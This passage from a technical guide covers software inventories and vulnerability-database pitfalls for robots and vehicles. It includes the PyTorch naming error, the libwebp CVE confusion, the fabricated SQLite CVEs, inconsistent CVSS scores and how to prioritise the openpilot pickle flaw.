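Cheng and colleagues searched for suspicious code instead of known component names. They used CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, which has to monitor the compilation of C++ projects. It therefore also analyses third-party code that the build downloads or generates. In their study, this code was in folders such as `build/` and `.cache/`.

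Some warnings in those folders disappeared between releases. Autoware 1.0 no longer had any in `build/`. In Apollo 9.0.0, the `.cache/` folder had 51 fewer errors and 11 fewer warnings, which the researchers attribute to newer third-party libraries. Apollo's own code had more errors in the same release. A team that looked only at the overall count could easily credit or blame the wrong developers, and without a record of library versions it could not tell which update caused the change.

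CodeQL reports possible flaws, many of which turn out to be harmless, but some are real. Integer overflows made up 59.6% of the problems it reported in the three projects. The researchers sent two examples to Autoware, whose developers fixed them within a month. One was in code that keeps a cropped region inside an image. The code added the region's offset to its width before comparing the sum with the image width, so the sum could overflow and pass the test, as in the libheif flaw.

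The study also shows that a vendored library can easily be mistaken for a project's own code. The researchers left third-party libraries out of their main totals, but these still include Apollo's folder `third_party/rtklib`, which averaged about 15 errors and 54 warnings per tested version. RTKLIB is an open-source library for precise satellite positioning, and Apollo's folder is probably a copy of it. Autoware has warnings in a component built around the same library. A tool that reads only manifests would probably not list RTKLIB for either project.

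### Checking whether the inventory is complete

The most direct check is to pick a decoder that the machine probably contains and search the finished image for it. Libpng normally includes the words "libpng version" in its compiled code. If `rootfs` is a folder with the unpacked image, this command lists every file that contains them:

```sh
find rootfs -type f -exec grep -la "libpng version" {} +
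```

The developers then match each compiled file in the result to an SBOM entry. On the robot with four copies, the search should find the system library, the OpenCV file, the library from the Python package and the chip maker's file. An empty result is weak evidence that the library is absent, because the text may be inside a compressed archive, or a supplier may have removed it. Searching for function names such as `png_read_info` can find some copies that the first search misses. Simon and colleagues built a similar search into their VERA tools, which look for a function name and show which programs call it.

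Some libraries have a built-in way to list their components. In Python, `cv2.getBuildInformation()` reports the image formats that OpenCV supports and, for many of them, whether it uses a bundled library or the system's. The command `python3 -m PIL.report` does much the same for Pillow. Developers should run both on the robot, since a laptop may have a different build.

While the perception process runs, Linux lists the files it has loaded in `/proc/<process number>/maps`, including plugins chosen after it started. The robot has to use all its functions during this check because a plugin for compressed video, for example, may not load until someone opens the remote view. Statically linked code will not appear separately in the list.

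Another useful check is to account for every file. On an Ubuntu-based robot, `dpkg -S` followed by a file's path shows which package installed it. Programs and libraries that belong to no package may have come from a supplier's archive or a developer's own build, and each needs its own explanation and SBOM entry.

The team should test the SBOM tool too. It can statically link an old libpng into a small program, add the program to a test image and see whether the tool lists the library. If it doesn't, the tool will probably miss other statically linked copies. A quicker test is to look for components that must be there, such as the C library and, on a ROS robot, the ROS packages. An inventory with zero dependencies, like the one for Autoware Core, would fail this test.

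## Looking components up in vulnerability databases

A team that knows its robot contains OpenCV 4.10.0 and PyTorch 2.9.1 can look up both versions in public databases of known flaws. A scanner does this automatically for every entry in an SBOM. It compares names and version numbers, so a wrong name or version range in a database can make it miss a real flaw or raise a false alarm.

### How a report becomes a record

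CVE-2026-24747, the 2026 flaw in PyTorch's strict pickle interpreter, got its number in a typical way. PyTorch's maintainers wrote an advisory on GitHub, crediting the researcher who found the flaw. GitHub then assigned the CVE number, which it can do because it is a *CVE Numbering Authority* (CNA). Many software companies and some open-source projects are CNAs for their own products. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, also assigns numbers, mainly for software that no other CNA covers.

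The CNA writes a CVE record with a description, links and usually the affected versions, and publishes it on the CVE list. Other organisations copy the record and add their own details. NVD, for example, adds severity scores, product names and flaw types, a step called *enrichment*.

| Database | Run by | Main addition | Entry for the PyTorch flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | NIST, the US standards institute | scores, flaw types, standard product names | CVE-2026-24747, product "linuxfoundation pytorch" |
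| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | names of installable packages | GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p, package "pytorch" |
| PyPA advisory database | Python Packaging Authority | names of packages on PyPI, Python's package index | PYSEC-2026-1856, "pytorch"; PYSEC-2026-2286, "torch" |
| European Vulnerability Database | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | a European number | EUVD-2026-4738 |
| Debian's security tracker | Debian | the status of each Debian release | CVE-2026-24747, source package "pytorch" |

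The European number and NVD's product name come from Enginsight's copy of the record. OSV collects entries from GitHub, PyPA, Debian and the CVE list in one format, so a search there can return several entries for one flaw. Copying can be quick; according to OSV, GitHub finished reviewing its advisory on 27 January 2026, about two hours before NVD published its entry.

### Matching a name and a version

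Scanners use two main naming systems. One is the NVD's CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), which identifies software by vendor and product, as in `cpe:2.3:a:opencv:opencv`. The other is the package URL, which also shows where the package comes from. For example, `pkg:pypi/torch` identifies a Python package on PyPI, and `pkg:deb/debian/opencv` identifies Debian's version of OpenCV.

After finding the name, the scanner checks the version. For CVE-2025-53644, the uninitialized-pointer flaw in OpenCV, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a range that starts at 4.10.0 and ends just before 4.12.0. A version *v* therefore matches if

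4.10.0 ≤ *v* < 4.12.0.

The scanner must compare the numbers between the dots, because in alphabetical order "4.9.0" comes after "4.10.0".

A single range of affected versions is not always enough to identify vulnerable releases. stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow* describes CVE-2022-41886, which TensorFlow's developers fixed in version 2.11 and also in 2.10.1, 2.9.3 and 2.8.4. A scanner that flags everything before 2.11 would wrongly flag 2.9.3.

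The range of affected versions can also change after publication. The first description of the OpenCV flaw covered all versions before 4.12.0. The record, last updated on 26 September 2025 (GCVE, 2025), now covers only 4.10.0 and 4.11.0. However, Alpine Linux's tracker has a matching rule that still starts at version 0. Whether a scanner flags OpenCV 4.6.0 on a robot therefore depends on which database it uses.

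Motional, a self-driving car company, built its own lookup tool because commercial scanners had gaps in their coverage of embedded and self-driving software. *CVE Tracker* (Scheidemantel, 2022) describes how the tool reads a project's dependency files, searches NVD and reports only the CVE records it has not reported before. In a demonstration project, it matched OpenCV 4.1.0 to CVE-2019-5064 and FFmpeg 4.3.1 to CVE-2022-1475. Engineers then had to work out whether the project could trigger each flaw.

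### The libwebp flaw listed under Chrome

On 11 September 2023, Google released a Chrome update for CVE-2023-4863, a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. The faulty code was in libwebp, the usual library for WebP images, but the CVE record was for Chrome. In *Re: CVE-2023-4863*, a message to a security mailing list, Bonaccorso (2023) quotes an earlier post noting that people wondered why Google had not assigned the number to libwebp.

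The flaw was another miscalculated buffer size. WebP's lossless format uses shorter bit patterns for more common values, and libwebp decodes them with lookup tables. Patterns of 9 to 15 bits need additional tables beyond the first. The library took the buffer size from a list that did not allow for these additional tables, so a crafted image could make it write past the end of the buffer.

For two weeks, a team that searched vulnerability databases for libwebp could have missed the flaw. Researchers at Rezilion, a software supply-chain security company, warned of this "blindspot" in The Record's *Vulnerability in popular ‘libwebp’ code more widespread than expected*. They found the library in popular container images, including those for Python and Nginx. Weaver (2024) reports in *Bringing in the BoM Squad, Part 2* that the flaw also affects Pillow. A robot could therefore have the flaw through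 Pillow's bundled copy of libwebp, even without Chrome or a separate libwebp package.

On 25 September Google published a second record, CVE-2023-5129, which listed libwebp versions from 0.5.0 up to but not including 1.3.2. By 28 September Google had rejected it as a duplicate, as Bonaccorso reported. Help Net Security's *Google "confirms" that exploited Chrome zero-day is actually in libwebp (CVE-2023-5129)* (2023) notes that the first record now included libwebp. Google did not explain the rejection. Satnam Narang of the scanner company Tenable, quoted by SecurityWeek, thought a second number made little sense because several vendors had already used the first for their libwebp patches. Others in the industry still wanted separate numbers.

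The correction left some confusion. The new description, reproduced by Vulners, refers to "Google Chrome prior to 116.0.5845.187 and libwebp 1.3.2", which a reader could take to mean that 1.3.2 is vulnerable, when it is the first fixed version. Rapid7's *Rocky Linux* (2023), an entry in the scanner company's database, still listed the rejected number in February 2025, along with a list of packages to upgrade.

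### "pytorch" and "torch"

PyTorch's Python package is called `torch`. PyPI also has a `pytorch` package, a placeholder that does not contain the library and has only two versions, 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. GitHub's advisory for CVE-2026-24747 lists `pytorch` rather than `torch`, so a scanner that looks for `torch` 2.9.1 by its exact name will miss the advisory, although that version is vulnerable.

GitHub had marked the advisory as reviewed. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*, reviewers find the correct package and check the affected versions against its release history. That check should have revealed the mistake, because the advisory gives 2.10.0 as the fixed version and the `pytorch` package never went past 1.0.2.

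Other databases then copied the name. It appears in GitLab's database and in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), a PyPA entry from 7 July that repeats GitHub's title and text. A separate PyPA entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), correctly lists `torch` from 1.0.0 to 2.9.1.

The correct entry has a publication date of 27 January 2026, but its number is higher than the 7 July entry's, so PyPA probably added it in July and kept the original date. If so, scanners that relied on PyPI package names could have missed the flaw for more than five months. OSV also has a version of the CVE record, but it lists PyTorch's source repository, so a search for the Python package might not find it. A scanner could still have found the flaw through NVD if it mapped `torch` to NVD's product name, "linuxfoundation pytorch".

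A team can test its scanner with a requirements file that contains only `torch==2.9.1`. If the results don't include CVE-2026-24747, the scanner probably has this naming problem or outdated data.

### Debian packages that only look vulnerable

Linux distributions often fix a flaw in the version of a library they already have, because moving to a new version could change how other programs behave. This is called a *backport*. The library's own version number stays the same, and only the distribution's suffix changes.

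For example, the record for CVE-2025-54874, OpenJPEG's half of the OpenCV problem, lists OpenJPEG 2.5.1 to 2.5.3 as affected. Debian 13 has version 2.5.3, but Debian lists that package, `2.5.3-2.1~deb13u1`, as fixed. A scanner that reads only "2.5.3" would report a flaw that Debian has already fixed.

Debian 13 ships OpenCV 4.10.0, which is in the affected range for CVE-2025-53644, but Debian's *Information on source package opencv* lists the flaw as resolved. Debian did not need to backport the fix. According to its notes on the flaw, the upstream fix changed a file in OpenCV's bundled copy of OpenJPEG, which Debian's package has left out since version 3.1.0. Ubuntu's tracker lists OpenCV as unaffected in every release from 14.04 to 25.04.

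This status covers only the `opencv` package. If Debian's OpenCV reads JPEG 2000 images through the system's OpenJPEG, a robot running Debian 13 still needs the updated `openjpeg2` package. Robots running Debian 11 or 12 do not, because their versions of OpenJPEG are older than the faulty code. If developers installed `opencv-python` 4.11.0.86 with pip, they need to check that copy separately because Debian does not maintain it.

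Debian's way of recording an unaffected package can be confusing. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2025-53644* (2025) gives the fixed version as `3.2.0+dfsg-1`, which is much older than the flaw. As a result, *Use of Uninitialized Variable Affecting opencv package* (2025), from the scanner company Snyk, advises Debian 13 users to upgrade to 3.2.0 or higher, which they already have. Snyk does warn that the version numbers in the description apply only to the upstream library.

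Old package versions in Debian don't always have backported security fixes. Debian lists PyTorch 1.13.1 in Debian 12 and 2.6.0 in Debian 13 as still vulnerable to CVE-2026-24747. It considers the flaw minor and has fixed it only in development releases.

### Records of flaws that did not exist

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published dozens of advisories, many of them for SQLite, a database library used in a huge number of devices. Many of the claimed flaws had CVE numbers and high severity scores. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that researchers at the security company JFrog audited 55 of the account's advisories and found that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified the details in its CVE record.

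Berger's article, dated 30 July, examines six of the SQLite claims. JFrog's researchers compared each claim with SQLite's source code, compiled the official releases and ran the advisory's example under AddressSanitizer. None of the examples caused a memory error. The function blamed in one advisory did not exist in the affected version, and another advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. The researchers also used a tool for detecting AI-generated text, but the references to nonexistent code are much stronger evidence.

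*Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists LibRaw, a library that decodes unprocessed photographs from digital cameras, as a target alongside SQLite. A team that maintains image software could therefore have received some of these false alarms.

Nobody had to reproduce a flaw before its record entered the databases. Berger says MITRE's public form does not verify a submitter's identity. Coopersmith says most CNAs that assign CVE numbers for other people's code rely on an honour system, because they often lack the money or software to test each claim. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), wrote that MITRE had not contacted his team.

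Two of the six records scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS. Red Hat gave one of them 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, so the false records lasted only a few days. That is still long enough to create needless work at a company that automatically opens an urgent task for every critical score. Berger warns that an AI agent might try to repair code that does not exist.

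A developer can often catch such a record in a minute by searching the stated version for the function it blames. In a copy of SQLite's source repository, the command for one of the false records is:

```sh
git grep -n "exprComputeOperands" version-3.41.0 -- src/
```

An empty result means version 3.41.0 does not contain the function. The developer should then check the maintainers' security page and look for a commit that fixes the flaw. Neither check is conclusive, since a real flaw may not have a fix yet.

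### NVD's change of 15 April 2026

Until 2026, NIST tried to enrich every CVE record, but it could not keep up (NIST, 2026). Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of records, which SecurityWeek lists:

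- flaws in the KEV catalog, the US cybersecurity agency's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, which NIST aims to enrich within one day
- flaws in software that US federal agencies use
- flaws in "critical software" as defined by Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order on cybersecurity

All other records still appear in NVD, but NIST labels them "Lowest Priority" and does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. It also moved backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. If the CNA has provided a severity score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record.

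It is hard to predict which robotics libraries will get priority. OpenCV may well qualify through use by a federal agency, but a camera driver from a small chip maker is less likely to. NIST acknowledges that the criteria may miss some potentially high-impact flaws.

Tenable, which sells an alternative source of data, points out that the change matters most for scanners that use NVD's product names (CPE names). If a record has no CPE name, a scanner that searches by CPE will not find it, and the component will appear unaffected. Motional's tool searched NVD in 2022 and would have the same problem if it still works that way.

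A scanner can often use the CNA's own product name and version range instead. The record for CVE-2025-54874, for example, lists "uclouvain" as the vendor and "openjpeg" as the product. This doesn't work if the CNA entered "n/a", as in some of the false SQLite records. It also helps to search GitHub's database and OSV, though GitHub is also struggling with record numbers of advisories and says complicated ones take disproportionately long to review.

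### What TensorFlow's CVE count measures

The number of CVE records for TensorFlow rose sharply until 2021 and then almost disappeared. The figures below come from stack.watch.

| Year | CVE records |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 |
| 2020 | 35 |
| 2021 | 201 |
| 2022 | 164 |
| 2023 | 22 |
| 2024 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 |
| 2026 (to April) | 0 |

The first four years add up to 407, the same total that Lai and colleagues found.

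Better code may explain part of the fall, but probably not much of it, because a large C++ codebase is unlikely to go from about 200 flaws a year to almost none so quickly. Twenty of the 22 records for 2023 have the same publication date, 25 March. Only five more followed in the next three years, and not all of them were new flaws in TensorFlow itself. The single record for 2024 describes a flaw that TensorFlow's developers had fixed in version 2.13, released in 2023. One of the two records for 2025 describes a flaw in TensorFlow Serving, a separate program for running models on servers.

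Research effort is a more likely explanation. Many of the 2022 and 2023 records describe the same kind of mistake in one operation after another, such as a missing check on a tensor's shape. We would expect this pattern if someone tested the operations systematically, and the count would fall when the testing stopped. But stack.watch does not list who found the flaws, so its figures cannot confirm this.

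Reporting policy could have had an equally large effect. At least 12 of the 20 records from 25 March describe only a crash, caused by a null pointer, an invalid calculation or a forbidden memory access. If a project stops treating such crashes as vulnerabilities, its number of new records can fall by more than half without any change to the code. A project also decides which fixes get a CVE number, and most of the TensorFlow flaws that Lai and colleagues counted never got one.

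Effort and policy therefore explain the figures better than code quality does, although the counts don't show how much each of the two contributed. A fairer test of code quality would be to run the same testing tool for the same amount of time on a 2022 release and a current one.

The same problem affects rankings such as Weaver's from July 2024, which put TensorFlow, with 426 CVE records, first among 300 Python AI libraries. Researchers' incentives can also inflate a count. SQLite's developers complain that people are rewarded for the number and severity of the CVE records they write.

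### Old OpenCV flaws with 2026 numbers

A team that scanned an old robot in July 2026 could have seen many OpenCV flaws that looked new. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2805* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read that affects OpenCV up to version 3.3, from 2017. Developers fixed it in `opencv-python` 3.3.1.11, but PyPA didn't publish its entry until 9 July 2026.

The year in a PyPA number is normally the year the entry joined PyPA's database, not the year someone found the flaw. PyPA appears to have added a large batch of older records in the summer of 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-233* (2026) dates from 25 June, while number 1856 dates from 7 July and 2805 from 9 July. If PyPA assigns numbers in order, it used more than 2,500 in two weeks, after 233 in almost six months. The PyTorch entry that repeats GitHub's text suggests that PyPA copied many of the older records from GitHub's database, though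 PyPA's entries contain no explanation for the increase.

Vulnerability databases have many old OpenCV flaws to add. Of the 32 resolved flaws on Debian's OpenCV page, 27 have CVE numbers from 2017 to 2019. These don't affect a robot with a current version of OpenCV. But one that still runs `opencv-python` 3.3.0.9 has had the out-of-bounds read all along, and a scanner that relied on PyPA's database may not have reported it until 2026. OSV's format has a field for a flaw's other identifiers, so a scanner can combine the PyPA, GitHub and CVE entries into one finding and show the earliest date.

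## Deciding which known flaws to fix first

A database search for a single robot can return hundreds of known flaws. ROS 2 alone still had 281 in the VERA scans after filtering. Every fix takes time to test and may break something else, so a team has to decide which flaws to fix first. Public ratings help, but the analysts who produce them do not know which machine a library will run on. The team has to find out whether outside data can reach the flaw, and what the machine might do if someone exploited it.

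### What the public ratings measure

| Rating | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | how easy a flaw is to exploit, and how much damage it can do to software and data | a score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | how likely it is that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days | a probability |
| KEV catalog | whether the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, knows of real exploitation | listed or not listed |
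| SSVC | how urgently a particular organisation should act | a decision, such as "scheduled" or "immediate" |

To score a flaw with CVSS, an analyst chooses values for factors such as the attacker's starting point and the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether the software keeps working), and a formula turns these values into a score. If the same image crashes a photo viewer and a drone's perception software, the effect on availability is the same. CVSS 4.0 has an optional Safety metric for possible injuries, but it doesn't change the score. A manufacturer can include safety when it adjusts the score for its own product, but the public score is normally the unadjusted one.

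EPSS scores come from a statistical model trained on past exploitation, much of it detected by sensors on ordinary computer networks. An attack on one company's delivery robots might never appear in that data. A listing in the KEV catalog is a strong reason to act quickly, but a flaw may be missing from it only because nobody was watching the affected machines.

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree from Carnegie Mellon University and CISA. CISA publishes its own answers for three branches: whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control of the software. Possible harm to people is a separate branch that each organisation has to assess for itself.

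These public ratings cannot measure physical harm, because that depends on the machine as well as the library. The same version of OpenCV might sort holiday photos on one computer and detect pedestrians on another.

### Reachability and suppliers' statements

Reachability means whether a product can run the flawed code on data an attacker can influence. A team can check this by first confirming that the build contains the flawed function, then looking for code that calls it, and finally tracing whether outside data reaches the function with the values needed to trigger the flaw.

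Tools can help with the middle stage by mapping which functions call which, but these maps often miss plugins, calls from Python into C++, and decoders that a library chooses while the program runs. Tools can instead record which functions run during a test, but this misses anything the test did not use. Failing to find a path to a flawed function is therefore weaker evidence that the flaw is unreachable than knowing the function is not in the build.

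How urgently a flaw needs fixing can depend on a single setting. GCVE describes a pickle flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models on servers. Before version 0.10.2, the affected service accepted connections from other computers, so anyone who could reach its network port could send it a malicious pickle. Version 0.10.2 restricted the service to connections from the same machine. Undoing that restriction could make the flaw reachable from the network again.

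Suppliers can publish their conclusions as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements, which scanners can read. Each statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular flaw: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". A "not affected" statement should include a reason, such as that the product doesn't contain the flawed code or that an attacker cannot control its input.

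The reason a product is unaffected by a flaw tells the customer when that might change. SUSE, a Linux company, lists all its OpenCV packages as "Not affected" by CVE-2025-53644, but gives no reason. The packages might be too old to contain the flaw, in which case an upgrade could introduce it. Or SUSE might build them without the relevant decoder, in which case a change to the build settings could make them vulnerable.

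### Adding safety and feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, requires a method that considers physical harm, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The team starts with the vehicle, lists what it needs to protect, such as steering commands, and describes how someone could interfere with each item.

The team then rates the possible impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. For safety, "severe" means life-threatening or fatal injuries. The team also traces the steps of each attack and rates their feasibility from very low to high. One accepted way is to consider the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. The team combines the impact and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, which the company uses to decide whether to reduce or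 accept the risk.

CVSS can contribute to the feasibility rating, but it cannot provide the safety rating. One rating can be high while the other is low, as with the malicious infotainment app that Simon and colleagues rated severe for safety but low for feasibility. The standard doesn't cover drones or warehouse robots, though their makers can use the same approach.

### Why one OpenCV flaw has such different scores

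CVE-2025-53644, the uninitialized-pointer flaw in OpenCV's JPEG 2000 reader, has at least four CVSS scores. SUSE lists two of its own alongside those from NVD and GitHub.

| Scored by | CVSS version | Score | Attacker's position | Difficulty | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 3.1 | 9.8 | network | low | high |
| SUSE | 3.1 | 7.3 | network | low | low |
| SUSE | 4.0 | 6.9 | network | low | low |
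| GitHub | 4.0 | 6.6 | local | high | high |

The 9.8 and the 7.3 differ only in the assumed damage. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable software, CVSS 3.1 adds two parts and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if high and 0.22 if low. The other four values represent the attacker's position, the difficulty, the privileges needed and whether a user has to do something. NVD and SUSE chose the same values for these, so the exploitability part is 3.89 for both:

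NVD: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) + 3.89 = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

SUSE: 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) + 3.89 = 3.37 + 3.89 = 7.26, rounded up to 7.3

SUSE doesn't explain why it considers the damage low. A crash normally counts as high damage to availability, and a stray write to memory can easily cause one, so NVD's choice seems easier to defend.

GitHub's 6.6 is on a different scale, but SUSE's 6.9 is on the same scale as GitHub's. The two scores are close, even though GitHub describes a difficult local attack with serious consequences and SUSE describes an easy network attack with mild ones. GitHub also lowered its score because only a proof of concept was known.

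A Julia advisory from June 2026 also gives a score of 6.6. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49252 · Julia · Opencv Jll* (2026), an entry in the security company's database, lists the same values as GitHub for every metric. The Julia community probably copied the score rather than making its own assessment.

A copy of MITRE's record lists an EPSS probability of 0.10%, or about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploitation over 30 days. If that stayed constant, the chance over a year would be about 1.2%. The copy also includes CISA's SSVC assessment: no known exploitation, not automatable, and partial technical impact.

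### Ranking it for a robot and for a server

Suppose a robot runs OpenCV 4.11.0 and its camera delivers raw frames. OpenCV resizes the frames but does not decode them, so nothing in front of the lens can reach the JPEG 2000 reader. If no other outside data reaches it either, the fix can wait for the next regular update. The team can start with a search of its own source code for OpenCV's image-reading functions:

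```sh
grep -rnE "imread|imdecode" src/
```

Each result needs checking, because the program may be reading map tiles or recordings from outside. An empty result doesn't prove that these functions are unused, since third-party code, such as the standard ROS plugin for compressed images, can also call them.

Now suppose a company's server runs the same version and reads JPEGs that customers upload. NVD's assumption of a network attack fits this server. OpenCV ignores file names, so a JPEG 2000 file renamed as a JPEG would still reach the flawed reader. GitHub may be right that the attack is difficult, since it depends on what an earlier function left in memory. But if the server restarts after every crash, an attacker can keep trying.

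The team should therefore fix the server first by updating it to OpenCV 4.12.0 as soon as they have tested that version. Until then, the server can check the first bytes of each upload and reject anything that is not a JPEG. The update is even more urgent if the server also prepares models or maps for vehicles. The CVSS and EPSS scores are the same for the robot and the server, so neither score can show which to fix first.

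### The openpilot pickle report

CVE-2026-12191 concerns openpilot 0.11. A user of VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers, reported it on 11 May 2026. VulDB published the record on 14 June.

VulDB's *Submit #825699*, the original report, lists 14 places where openpilot loads pickle files without restricting their contents. Seven are in `modeld.py`, which runs the driving model, and three are in the driver-monitoring program. The other four are in tools for building, testing and debugging. The files contain neural networks, descriptions of their inputs and outputs, and compiled code for adjusting camera images. Since a pickle file can run code as it loads, anyone who can replace one of these files can run their own code the next time the program starts. According to the report, `modeld.py` runs as root, so any code in the pickle files it loads would too.

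Anyone with a copy of the 0.11 source code can check the list:

```sh
git grep -nE "pickle\.loads?\(" -- selfdrive/
```

The *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* supports the central point by describing how the neural networks arrive as ONNX files, which the device compiles for its GPU and stores as pickle files. The exact count and the claim about root privileges come only from the VulDB report.

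The person who reported the flaw demonstrated it on a PC, in a container that imitated openpilot's loading code and that they had set to run as root. The demonstration confirmed that pickle can run code, which Python's documentation already warns about, but it did not show how an outsider could get a file onto a comma device.

According to NVD, which repeats VulDB's description, the vendor "did not respond in any way." All four links in the CVE record lead to VulDB, and the record contains no fixed version and no confirmation or rebuttal from comma.ai. However, CXSecurity's *Comma Openpilot Insecure Default Configuration* describes an earlier review that found the product "pretty solid" and says the developers made changes after receiving the review's suggestions.

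The ratings are no more consistent than those for OpenCV. *CVE-2026-12191* (2026), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.5 from VulDB and 7.1 in NVD's copy, although the metric values are the same. The scores probably differ because only the lower one accounts for the exploit being a proof of concept. The Safety metric is "not defined", even though the software helps steer a car. CISA rates the technical impact as total and exploitation as "none", which in SSVC normally means that there is neither active exploitation nor a public proof of concept, but VulDB's report includes a proof of concept.

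CIRCL also gives the openpilot flaw an EPSS probability of 0.137%, slightly higher than the OpenCV flaw's. Yet the openpilot flaw ranks above only about 3% of all scored flaws, while the OpenCV flaw ranks above about 28%. The two figures probably come from different dates, with the scores of other flaws changing in between. EPSS percentiles are therefore comparable only if they are from the same day.

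Many scanners may not report the flaw. NVD is not prioritizing the record for enrichment, and CIRCL's *GHSA-wp3f-pcm8-3jxw* (2026) shows that GitHub has not reviewed its own copy, which lists no affected package.

### Does replacing the file give an attacker anything new?

On an ordinary comma device, a person who can replace a model file can probably also edit `modeld.py`, and so can run their own code without exploiting pickle. In that case, the unrestricted pickle loading gives them no additional access.

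The device's design supports this view. In *connect to a comma 3X or comma four*, comma.ai describes the device as a normal Linux computer that owners can log in to over SSH, a standard protocol for remote access. Owners first have to enable SSH and enter a GitHub username, which the device uses to get their public keys. Subscribers can log in from anywhere, so the "local access" in the CVE record could include someone far away who has stolen the owner's private key.

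Owners can also replace the software. The project's README, *openpilot*, says that setup accepts a web address for custom software. batpilot's *SSH Method* explains how to delete the whole openpilot folder and install sunnypilot, a modified version, in its place. The VulDB report mentions a compromised update as another route of attack, but such an update could replace the program as well as the models.

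Products that protect programs and models differently may have a real security boundary between the two. Suppose a manufacturer builds a robot on openpilot's code, and the robot checks a digital signature on every program before running it. If it doesn't also check the pickle files, someone who can write only to the model folder can get around the signature check. Signing the original ONNX files would not be enough, because the robot creates the pickle files from them later.

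Delivering models separately from programs can also create a security boundary. sunnypilot lets users switch between driving models. If a product downloads such models from a different server than its programs, an attacker who takes over only the model server could change how the car drives but should not be able to run commands on its computer. Loading the models with unrestricted pickle would let that attacker run commands too.

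File permissions could also matter on an ordinary device. The VulDB report says the pickle files are in openpilot's own model folder, but the codebase analysis gives an example in `/tmp`, where any account on a Linux computer can normally create files. If openpilot loads a pickle file from there, a program with few privileges might be able to plant one and gain root access. Whether openpilot does this is the first thing to check, because it would make the flaw serious even without signing or separate delivery.

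Unless that check finds such a path, the openpilot flaw on an ordinary comma device can be fixed in a regular release. The fix is urgent for a product that signs its programs but not its models, or that accepts models from people who aren't allowed to install programs.

The physical consequences also depend on the panda, a separate processor between the main computer and the car. According to the codebase analysis, it blocks control messages after the driver brakes, and it limits steering so that moving the car 1 metre sideways takes at least 0.9 seconds. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres of space on each side, so a harmful command within the limits could take it over the line in about a second, before many drivers would react. The risk also depends on whether the main computer can replace the panda's software, which is how Valasek and Miller got past a similar second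 chip in the Jeep.

The VulDB report suggests replacing pickle with safetensors or ONNX. These formats could hold the original networks but not the compiled GPU code, which is probably why openpilot uses pickle. The report also suggests loading only permitted classes, but its example list permits everything in certain packages, which creates the same risk that made NeMo's second check necessary. Another of its suggestions is to sign the files. If the device compiles them itself, comma.ai can't sign them in advance, but the device could store them where only a trusted account can write.

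### An order for the decisions

1. Confirm that the flaw is real and that the machine contains an affected copy, including copies inside other packages.
2. Check the KEV catalog and suppliers' notices for known exploitation. If someone is already exploiting the flaw and outside data might reach it, install the fix or switch off the affected function before doing the remaining steps.
3. Trace the outside data separately for each place where the component runs. If the answer is unclear, assume the flaw is reachable.
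4. Compare what the attacker needs with what the attacker gains. A flaw that gives no new access can usually wait.
5. Work out the worst plausible physical result, including that of a simple crash, and what would limit it.
6. Estimate the time, skill and access an attack would take.
7. Set a deadline. Reachable flaws that could injure someone come first, including those on servers that supply software or models to vehicles. Other reachable flaws come next, then unreachable ones. Use CVSS and EPSS only to order flaws within each group.
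8. Record the reasons, the software version and any change that would require a new decision.

Teams often make the mistake of sorting the whole list by CVSS score, which would give the robot and the upload server the same urgency. Averaging scores from different sources doesn't fix this. VulDB's *Comma AI Openpilot 0.11 Pickle modeld.py pickle.load/pickle.loads deserialization* (2026) includes such an average, called a "Meta Score". For the OpenCV flaw, the average of 9.8, 7.3 and 6.6 is 7.9, but this mixes two versions of CVSS and doesn't reflect the risk to either the robot or the server.

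Another error is to apply a supplier's statement too widely, such as by assuming that SUSE's "Not affected" covers a copy of OpenCV installed with pip. A missing score can also mislead, because it may mean only that nobody has assessed the flaw.

The easiest error to overlook is treating an "unreachable" flaw as permanently unreachable. Suppose the robot's maker switches to a wireless camera that sends compressed images. If the new software passes them to OpenCV's general decoding function, the JPEG 2000 flaw may become reachable, even though neither OpenCV nor the CVE record has changed. A scanner that still has the old "not affected" decision will not report the flaw.

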